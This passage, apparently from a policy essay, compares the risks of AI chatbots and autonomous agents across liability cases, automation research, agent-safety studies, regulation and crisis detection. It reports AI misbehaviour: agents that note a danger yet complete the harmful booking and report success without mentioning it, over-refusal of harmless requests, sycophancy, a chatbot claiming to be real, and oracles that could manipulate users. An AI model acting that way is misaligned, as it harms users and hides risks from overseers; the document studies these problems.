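That leaves people who understand the risk and accept it, and people who want the harm, such as a man who asks for a sexual deepfake of a colleague. Even in these cases, the first party may share the blame. Hart and Honoré treated advice and persuasion separately, as cases where one person gives another a reason to act, so a persuader can be responsible for something the listener freely chose to do. Courts also make an exception when the second act is the very thing the first party should have guarded against. In 1948 an English court held a decorator liable after he left a client's house unlocked and a thief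 got in.

### How courts have treated the argument

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer, who used the app, took his own life. She also sued Google and the app's two founders. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. At this early stage the court had to treat her factual allegations as true, so it made no findings about what had happened.

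The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. The court agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech at all. The judge cited a Supreme Court justice's question about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

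The defendants also argued that the app was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. The court treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in its design, such as missing age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms, but it did not treat the ideas and expressions in the conversations as a product.

In her negligence claim, Garcia argued that because the company controlled the app, it owed her son the kind of duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. The court found no authority for this, but held that the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control that risk. That holding is close to the exception for the unlocked house.

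On causation, the court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. On the failure to warn, it accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. This was enough for the claims to proceed, but the ruling left open whether a jury would have decided that her son's own act broke the chain of causation.

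*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, rejects much of this reasoning. It argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that there is no real line between the app's defects and its content because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. Sycophancy illustrates the second objection because it results from training choices, which seem like part of the design, but consists entirely of what the chatbot writes.

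No appeals court resolved the disagreement in this case. The parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Later rulings have been mostly procedural. In February 2026, a California judge grouped a set of suits against OpenAI for joint handling in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

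In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. OpenAI had objected that a related case was already in state court. Seeborg answered that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the son's suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The intervening-act argument also applies differently to the two deaths. The son's choice, if he was capable of one, might count against a claim for his own death, but his mother made no such choice.

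In a related argument about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation and each case's facts. In California, where many of them are pending, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Harm can have several substantial factors, so a user's decision to act does not automatically clear the company. But none of these rulings has yet settled how much weight the user's decision carries.

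### Blame and harm are separate

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same dangerous advice, and 600 follow it and get hurt. The readers' choices reduced the harm only because 400 of them didn't follow the advice. The intervening-act argument is about who is responsible for the 600 injuries, and the number is the same whether we blame the company, the readers or both.

The fact that the user makes the decision therefore does not make chat low-stakes. The gunman at Florida State University is responsible for the shooting, but if ChatGPT encouraged him, as the lawsuit alleges, that encouragement was still dangerous to the people he shot.

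Blame affects future harm because a company that expects courts to blame its users has less reason to pay for safeguards. According to ThePrint, the family's lawyer in the Raine case accused OpenAI of trying to "find fault in everyone else", including the boy himself. OpenAI may turn out to be right about the law, but a rule that always blamed the user would leave prevention to the person least able to do it.

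In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm from their chatbots, even though they can't fully control what a chatbot writes. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. Reports of suicides among young men followed the publication of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, but a novelist can't see how each reader is responding or rewrite the book while they are reading it, whereas AI companies can monitor conversations and update their chatbots after release. This argument depends on how much control a company keeps, which is a matter of degree, and it applies to both chat and agents.

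### Advice as partial automation

The case for a difference of degree begins with older research on machines such as autopilots. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any task that a machine might take over into four stages:

1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. choosing what to do
4. carrying out the choice

A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Someone who asks a chatbot which savings account to open may hand over most of the first three stages, because the chatbot finds the accounts, compares them and recommends one. The person still has the final say, but if they accept the recommendation without looking further, they do only the last stage themselves.

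Parasuraman and colleagues also used a ten-level scale for the choice and its execution. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The levels in the middle cover most of today's chatbots and agents:

| Level | What the computer does | Present-day example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | Chatbot giving advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Agent that asks first |
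| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Agent with a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Agent that reports back |

Chat and a cautious agent are next to each other on this scale, at levels 4 and 5. Moving from chat to the cautious agent saves the user some typing. At level 6, the agent acts unless the user stops it. Any difference in kind therefore seems to lie between these two sorts of agent rather than between agents and chat.

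The incidents that Wang and colleagues collected also support the view that chat and agents differ in degree. They sorted the failures into 12 types, such as errors that nobody notices and actions that nobody can undo. They also separated low-autonomy cases, in which a person was involved in each action, from high-autonomy cases, in which the system took the lead. All 12 types occurred at both levels, but with more autonomy they took different forms, which often affected more people and were harder to reverse.

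Low autonomy does not guarantee low stakes. One chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet, and he died while trying to get there.

About 65 per cent of the incidents in the collection involved low autonomy. This doesn't mean that chat is more dangerous, because far more people may have used low-autonomy systems and the collection includes only reported incidents. The low-autonomy category also includes a few voice assistants that acted unprompted, so it isn't quite the same as chat. One of these assistants recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee.

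### An older dispute about AI that only answers

AI safety researchers argued about this question long before modern chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't try to make anyone drive it. He thought a much more powerful AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served a goal, explain that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, and let the user decide what to do.

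Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that Google Maps is a misleading example. Drivers know what they want from a route and can easily understand what following it involves. A plan to cure a disease or reform an economy could have thousands of consequences, too many for any summary to list. To show the user the ones that matter, the AI would have to know what the user cares about, which is a large part of the alignment problem that tools were supposed to avoid.

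In the same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a paper on "oracles", AI systems that affect the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people it talked to. They considered precautions such as limiting the kinds of answer it could give and resetting it between conversations.

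These writers all had in mind an AI far more capable than its users, but much of their dispute applies to chat today. Karnofsky was right that a user can decide whether to follow an answer, but has no such choice once the AI has acted. But Yudkowsky's objection holds even without a superintelligent planner. A patient who doesn't know that two symptoms are connected can't check a diagnosis that ignores one of them, however simple the answer is.

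Chatbots also fall short of the tool Karnofsky described. He wanted the user to see the alternatives and their likely effects, but a chatbot often gives one answer. In his account, Google Maps had no goal of getting the driver to follow the route, but developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of the replies, so the training favours some user reactions over others. Most consumer chatbots also lack the precautions Armstrong and colleagues considered. They answer in free text on almost any subject, and many remember earlier conversations.

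### Chat products that act, and people who stop checking

Chat and agent products are also merging. In October 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, inside ChatGPT (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Users can now get advice from an assistant and then have agents act within the same app. The trust they built over months of harmless questions is likely to carry over when the product starts taking actions.

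Even an app that seems only to talk may also take actions. Some people who used Meta's AI app weren't fully aware that it was publishing their conversations, including medical questions and details of intimate relationships, in a public feed. Reading the chatbot's replies didn't protect them, because the harm came from what the app did with their own messages.

Some agents are closer to chat than they appear, because a person has to approve their actions. The person has a real veto only if they keep reviewing the requests, and automation bias makes that less likely over time. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely. Wang and colleagues give the example of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. During 37 minutes of the trip that killed him, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds.

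Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe because of approval fatigue. As an invented example, suppose each of an agent's tasks has 40 steps, two of them irreversible. A user who has to approve every step catches 30 per cent of the harmful mistakes, while a user who approves only the irreversible steps catches 80 per cent of the mistakes in those.

| Mistakes that get through | Approve every step | Approve only irreversible steps |
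|---|---|---|
| In irreversible steps (20 in all) | 14 | 4 |
| In reversible steps (380 in all) | 266 | 380 |

The second policy lets through more mistakes in total but fewer irreversible ones. Chat resembles the first policy because nothing marks the few sentences that could do lasting damage. An agent that asks for approval at the right moments could therefore give its user a better chance of preventing serious harm than a chatbot does.

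### Moving savings in three ways

One task handled in three ways can show what changes between chat and agents. A woman has £40,000 in a savings account and wants a better rate. The AI picks a one-year account that doesn't allow early withdrawals, although she needs £15,000 for a new roof in March. In the first version, a chatbot recommends the account and she opens it herself. In the second, an agent fills in the transfer order and waits for her approval. In the third, an agent with access to her bank moves the money and tells her afterwards.

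| | Advice | Draft order | Autonomous transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, from mistake to effect | Hours or days | Minutes | Seconds |
| Reversible before the transfer | Yes | Yes | Only if someone is watching |
| Reversible after the transfer | No | No | No |
| Number of checks | 3: she reads the advice, reads the new account's terms and passes the bank's checks | 2: she reads the order and the bank checks it | 1: the bank's checks |
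| Who can stop it | She, anyone she talks to, the bank | She, the bank | The bank, or the developer if it reacts in time |

Once her money has moved, it is equally hard to get back in all three versions, because whether a transfer can be reversed depends on the account and not on who or what made it. The bank's checks also protect her less than they appear to, because they are meant to catch fraud and this transfer is genuine.

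The harm formula gives a rough idea of how much the woman's involvement is worth. An agent that acts alone turns every flaw into an action, while a chatbot turns only a share of (1 − d) × a into actions. The saver's presence therefore divides the harm by:

1 ÷ ((1 − d) × a)

Suppose that 10,000 savers use such a system and it makes a harmful mistake for 2 per cent of them, or 200 people. For d, we can use the rate at which people rejected wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about 20 per cent. For a, we can use the 75.6 per cent of participants in the British trial who said they followed advice. These figures come from puzzles and personal problems, so they are only stand-ins for figures on financial advice.

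| | Notice the mistake | Money moved wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40 | 121 |
| Draft order, if everyone who misses the mistake approves | 40 | 160 |
| Autonomous transfer | 0 | 200 |

On these assumptions, the autonomous agent does about 1.7 times as much harm as the chatbot, which is a difference of degree. If savers noticed 90 per cent of mistakes, only 15 would move their money wrongly, and the agent would do 13 times as much harm as the chatbot. The gap therefore depends on how well people check, and it is fairly small if they check poorly.

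But speed and repetition can make the gap much larger. An agent might look for a better rate every month, while a person asks a chatbot once a year. If both had the same flaw rate, the agents would make 2,400 bad transfers a year, compared with 121 by chatbot users.

A delay also gives other people time to help. Suppose the 121 savers who follow the chatbot's advice do so at an even rate over 20 days, and the developer discovers the fault after two days. Only about 12 would have moved their money by then, and a prompt warning could still protect the other 109. The agents would already have made all 200 transfers. But the delay helps only if the developer contacts those savers as well as correcting the chatbot.

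### The same model, asked and acting

Two studies suggest that a model may do things as an agent that it would refuse or advise against in chat. If so, the comparison above was wrong to assume that the model is equally likely to make a mistake in either role.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave models the same 52 malicious requests, including requests for fake news and for instructions to make drugs, once with instructions like those of an ordinary chat assistant and once with instructions that let them use a computer through typed commands. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful success rose from 4 per cent as a chatbot to 21 per cent as an agent, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 10 to 44 per cent.

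The researchers also gave the agents 52 malicious tasks that required a computer, such as disabling a firewall. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90 per cent of them, and GPT-5, which completed the fewest, still completed 42 per cent. GPT-5's rate fell to 21 per cent when it had to use a mouse and screen instead of typed commands, mostly because agents were less skilled in that setting and often got stuck after opening the wrong program. How dangerous an agent is therefore depends on its tools as well as its willingness to carry out harmful tasks.

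These models are old, and each one attempted each task only once. The study is also about users who want to do harm, so a human reader would be no protection in either setting. But it shows that a developer can't assume a model that refuses in chat will also refuse as an agent.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests, which are closer to everyday use. In one task, a user asks an agent to deal with a colleague's email about booking a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. Another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, so the agent has to connect the two facts before confirming the booking.

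The researchers built 600 such scenarios and made several versions of each. One version was safe, for example with the hot tub at 32 °C. In another, the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence.

| Models and situation | Harmful bookings or similar actions |
|---|---|
| Open-weight and flagship models, without written reasoning | 70.9–91.6% |
| The same group, reasoning before each action | 17.5–51.9% |
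| The same group, when the user states the danger | 1.1–22.0% |
| Claude and GPT models | 0–3.6% |

The agents had nearly always opened the page with the crucial fact. Zhou and colleagues then showed some of the models the same pages together and asked whether to proceed or stop. When they could reason first, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks. Yet as agents they had carried out 18 to 51 per cent of those tasks. They recognised the danger when asked about more than four-fifths of the tasks they had carried out. Some wrote down the danger while working, but still confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the danger.

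The Claude and GPT models rarely did harm, but for three of the five versions tested this was partly because they did not finish the work. Those three completed only 24 to 66 per cent of the safe tasks, while the open-weight and flagship models completed at least 92 per cent. A version of GPT-6.1 had the best balance, doing harm in 3.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks and finishing 84 per cent of the safe ones.

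The two studies seem to support a difference in kind, because a model can rightly advise against an action and then take it anyway. But part of the gap in SEAM comes from how the researchers questioned the model. Asking it directly hinted that something might be wrong, and they also showed it all the relevant pages at once. When they instead interrupted agents just before the final click and asked whether to go ahead, harmful confirmations fell by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The agents seldom took account of a fact they had read in an email several screens earlier.

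The agents also ignored other kinds of information on the screen. When Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with spending limits, one model exceeded the limit in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. The agents' problem was therefore partly a general failure to apply what they had read, and a chatbot could fail in the same way. If someone mentions a pregnancy and asks for spa recommendations 50 messages later, the chatbot has to connect the two. In DelusionEval, longer histories made some chatbot failures more common.

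### Which differences are gradual and which are breaks

| Feature | Gradual or a break? |
|---|---|
| Share of the task that the AI does | Gradual |
| Number and quality of human checks | Gradual, until the last check disappears |
| Reach beyond the user | Gradual, and possible in chat |
| Reversibility | Depends on the action, not on the type of AI |
| Speed | A break once the effect comes before anyone can react |
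| Need for a person's cooperation | A break |

The clearest distinction is between systems that need a person to agree before each effect and systems that don't. It matters most when a model is trying to do harm, because one person's refusal can stop the whole plan. It matters less for ordinary mistakes, because people will usually go along with a mistake they haven't noticed.

This break doesn't separate chatbots from agents, however. An agent that prepares a payment and waits for approval is like a chatbot that recommends the payment, because in both cases a person decides whether to make it. Some effects of chat are more like those of autonomous agents, because they happen without anyone approving them first. A false claim can mislead a person, or a cruel reply hurt them, as they read it.

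People outside the conversation don't get to consent, whether the user is talking to a chatbot or directing an agent. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge ordered it to stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Only the man and OpenAI could control his conversations, so the woman had to go to court to protect herself, and she would have been no more able to stop an agent.

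A person can also take part without really deciding anything. A chatbot may tell someone with a broken laptop to copy a line of code into a command window and press Enter. The user carries out the action, so by the usual definition this is chat. But if the user can't read the code, the only real protection is that the code is correct, as it would be with an agent.

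## What standard chat is held to, and what a higher one would cost

A safety standard based only on whether a system can act by itself would not cover the user who pastes in a command he can't read.

### Two ways to set the standard

Developers and lawmakers could hold all chat to one standard and all agents to a higher one. Or they could set the standard by context, and require more care from both when the subject is health or an election, or when the user is a child or in crisis.

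Suppose one person asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with lithium, and another tells an agent to reorder printer paper. A rule based on the interface would require more care with the paper order, while a rule based on context would require more care with the medicines. More care with the medicines seems right, because ibuprofen can raise lithium to poisonous levels, whereas the paper can be returned. A rule based on context can still set a higher standard for agents. An agent that ordered the ibuprofen itself would need to meet a higher standard than a chatbot that only answered the question.

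The interface rule is much easier to apply, though. A developer knows before release whether a product can spend money or delete files, but has to work out from the conversation whether a user is fourteen or suicidal. Many of the drawbacks of a context rule come from wrong guesses about the user.

### European rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design their AI systems to tell people they are dealing with an AI (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The duty applies whatever a system's risk category (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), although the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Companies can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious from context (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*).

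This protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but not people who know what it is and believe it anyway. In the British trial of personal advice, most participants said they had followed the advice despite a similar notice. Everyone saw the notice, so the trial can't show how much difference it made.

The EU AI Act has also banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover (Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*). The ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation. In both cases, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm (Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited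 AI Practices*).

A company can break the ban on manipulative techniques without intending to manipulate anyone, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. That could matter for sycophancy, which developers usually produce by accident. But the ban also requires significant harm, which is a high threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat companion chatbots designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause such harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive (Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The ban probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that takes the user's side in a family quarrel or one that makes an honest mistake about a dose.

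### State laws in the United States

California's first law on the subject, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers "companion chatbots". These are systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition turns on what a system can do and not on how a company markets it, so it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Companies that offer companion chatbots must:

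- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued

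People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But except on suicide and self-harm, the law sets almost no standard for what a chatbot tells an adult. It has no rule about false medical advice, political persuasion or replies that confirm a delusion.

Other states have followed a similar pattern. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compared the laws passed by the start of September 2026:

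| Feature | States, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Law already in force | 3 |
| Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI | 12 |
| Companies must detect suicidal or self-harm messages and refer users to help | 12 |
| Extra protection for minors | 10 |
| Covers any bot that simulates human conversation | 5 |
| Companies must try to estimate users' ages | 2 |

The other nine laws take effect in 2027. Some address harms that appeared in the chat logs. Washington, for example, restricts chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Colorado restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, including lawyers and dietitians, but a chatbot can give the same legal or dietary advice without claiming a licence.

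On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a stronger law for children, SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It replaces SB 243's rules for known minors; from July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot (CalMatters, 2026, *SB 1119*).

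The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists the bill's main provisions. Companies must check users' age brackets, submit to independent audits, and notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm. By default, they must limit how long children can use a chatbot and how much it remembers. They can also be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against harmful replies, including excessive flattery and emotional manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family. California therefore now regulates sycophancy, but only for children, so these rules would not have covered the man in his thirties who refused an antipsychotic on ChatGPT's advice.

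An earlier California bill would have banned companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, among other things. Governor Newsom vetoed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Connecticut has since adopted a similar test. This test is harder to meet than a requirement to take reasonable measures, because a company can take such measures and still be unable to rule out a bad reply. A court that read Connecticut's test strictly could force companies to keep minors off general-purpose chatbots.

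These laws set the standard partly by context, since they single out children and people in crisis. But when an adult asks about medicines, money or an election, the laws require little more than a notice that the answer comes from an AI.

### What the companies require of themselves

In practice, each company sets its own standard for most conversations with adults. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them not to flatter users and rules out mass manipulation. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section against language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model, and extended its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania.

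Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It also recognizes that unhelpful answers have real downsides. When a request is borderline and its context is unknown, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them.

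Both companies test for some of these problems. OpenAI's standard pre-release tests now cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies as well as self-harm. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, cover sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and replies about suicide. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had replied appropriately to more than 98 per cent of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations, the figure was 86 per cent.

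In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec and its rules for users instead.

Company standards cover far more than the laws do, but each company chooses its own tests and pass marks and can change them. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because its release process had no test for sycophancy. The tests score replies, so they don't show what happened to the people who read them.

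### How experts rank the risks

Lawmakers have concentrated on suicide and children, but many AI specialists are more worried about other dangers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

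For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For the main ratings, the experts assumed that companies and governments would take no extra precautions.

False information ranked fifth, with an average severity of 3.44 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and cyber-offence, scored only slightly higher, at 3.49. But experts gave false information a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. They gave a figure of about 17 per cent for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, the risk most closely tied to autonomous systems.

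Loss of human agency, which includes people handing important decisions to AI, was not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often put in their top three concerns. Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers emotional dependence and trusting AI in a medical emergency, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among top concerns.

The severity scale may explain part of that gap. It covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but had no separate category for loneliness, dependence or mental illness. An expert who feared that millions of people would become a little more isolated would have struggled to record that concern. Experts also rated severity only for risks they knew about, whereas everyone chose top concerns from the full list.

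The results give some support to a higher standard for autonomous systems, because experts saw more danger of catastrophe from misaligned AI than from false information. But the experts were rating kinds of harm, not kinds of product, and both chatbots and agents can spread false information. The study's definition of dangerous capabilities also includes persuasion.

The percentages are also opinions, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not trained forecasters and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Of the participants whose region was known, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America.

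The experts agreed more about who should prevent the harm. They judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing those risks. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The human-reader premise nearly reverses this, because it treats the user as the main safeguard. Some experts dissented, including one who compared AI to a knife and argued that a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would end up selling only blunt knives.

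### What people could lose

If a higher standard made chatbots less useful, that would be a loss in mental health, where a chatbot can help people who might otherwise get no treatment. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy. The 210 adults in the trial had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

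Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so this comparison can make a treatment look better than it would if compared with another form of support. The comparison is still relevant because many people with depression get no treatment.

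Unlike a general chatbot, Therabot was trained on therapy conversations its developers had written for the purpose. Its trial excluded people who were actively suicidal or psychotic, and staff monitored the messages and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or Therabot gave an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore shows what a chatbot can do when held to a high standard, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT or Claude would do the same. In the British trial, a single conversation with GPT-4o produced no lasting benefit.

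A badly designed standard could remove the help along with the danger. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he doesn't want to be alive, and it gives him a helpline number and says nothing more. The number may be useful, but if he has already called it, or is afraid that someone will send the police, he has lost the only conversation he was willing to have. People who use a chatbot because they can't afford a provider may also be unable to follow advice to see a professional.

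Outright refusals of harmless requests seem to have become much rarer. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them. In Anthropic's December 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm, its newest models refused fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. The two tests used different questions, so the figures do not directly measure progress.

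Counting refusals also misses answers that are polite but incomplete, such as the stop-smoking advice that often left out approved medicines when a teenager seemed to be asking. After a refusal, the teenager at least knows to look elsewhere, whereas an answer without the medicines looks complete. Agents have a related problem, since some of the models that rarely did harm in Zhou and colleagues' tests also left many safe tasks unfinished.

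The drawback of age checks is that they affect adults too, because a company has to find out which users are children. California's method is relatively mild, because the phone's operating system or app store passes on only an age bracket, but the bracket will be wrong when a child borrows a parent's phone. Identity documents or face scans might be more accurate, but they would attach a name or a face to some of the most private conversations people have.

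Notifying parents could save a child's life, but it could also keep a teenager from talking about a violent parent, or teach children to describe suicidal thoughts in words the detector doesn't recognise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argued that California's new social media law would cut young people off from essential information. The American Innovators Network said SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

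Some improvements don't require such a sacrifice. A chatbot that asks when a headache began, or argues only from accurate claims, serves its users better without having to guess who they are or refuse them anything. Developers can make these changes for everyone. The hard trade-offs arise when a system has to identify a few users and treat them differently.

### Missed crises and false alarms

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent makes it possible to see how hard this is. Among a million users, 1,500 would be in crisis and 998,500 would not. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

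- Crises caught: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- Crises missed: 1,500 − 1,350 = 150
- False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Only about 12 per cent of the alarms would be real, because people who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one.

The developer can make the detector more or less cautious, but either change reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The detection rates below are invented.

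| Detector | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Catches 98%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |

As the detection rate rises, each extra person caught brings more false alarms. Raising the rate from 70 to 90 per cent adds about 30 false alarms for each extra person in crisis who is detected, and raising it from 90 to 98 per cent adds about 333. With 800 million weekly users, the detector with a 90 per cent rate would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week and miss 120,000 who were in crisis.

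Whether 333 false alarms are too many depends on what the chatbot does after each one. If it adds a helpline number and keeps talking, most people will lose a few seconds, which may be worth it to reach one more person in danger. If it ends the conversation or contacts the police, the same 333 mistakes could do a lot of harm.

A developer can therefore use a sensitive detector to trigger gentle responses and a much stricter one to trigger drastic responses. The chatbot might begin by asking directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, which has little downside and produces better evidence for the next decision. SB 1119 works similarly. It requires a company to offer crisis support in the app, but to notify a parent only when a threat is credible and imminent or when the company knows the child has already self-harmed.

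The reports that SB 243 requires will not show whether a company's detector misses too many crises or raises too many false alarms. If every alarm led to a referral, a company using the most sensitive detector in the table would report about 51,400 referrals per million users, and one using the least sensitive would report about 2,050. A reader could not tell from either number how many people in crisis the company had missed, or how many others had stopped confiding in the chatbot because of a false alarm.
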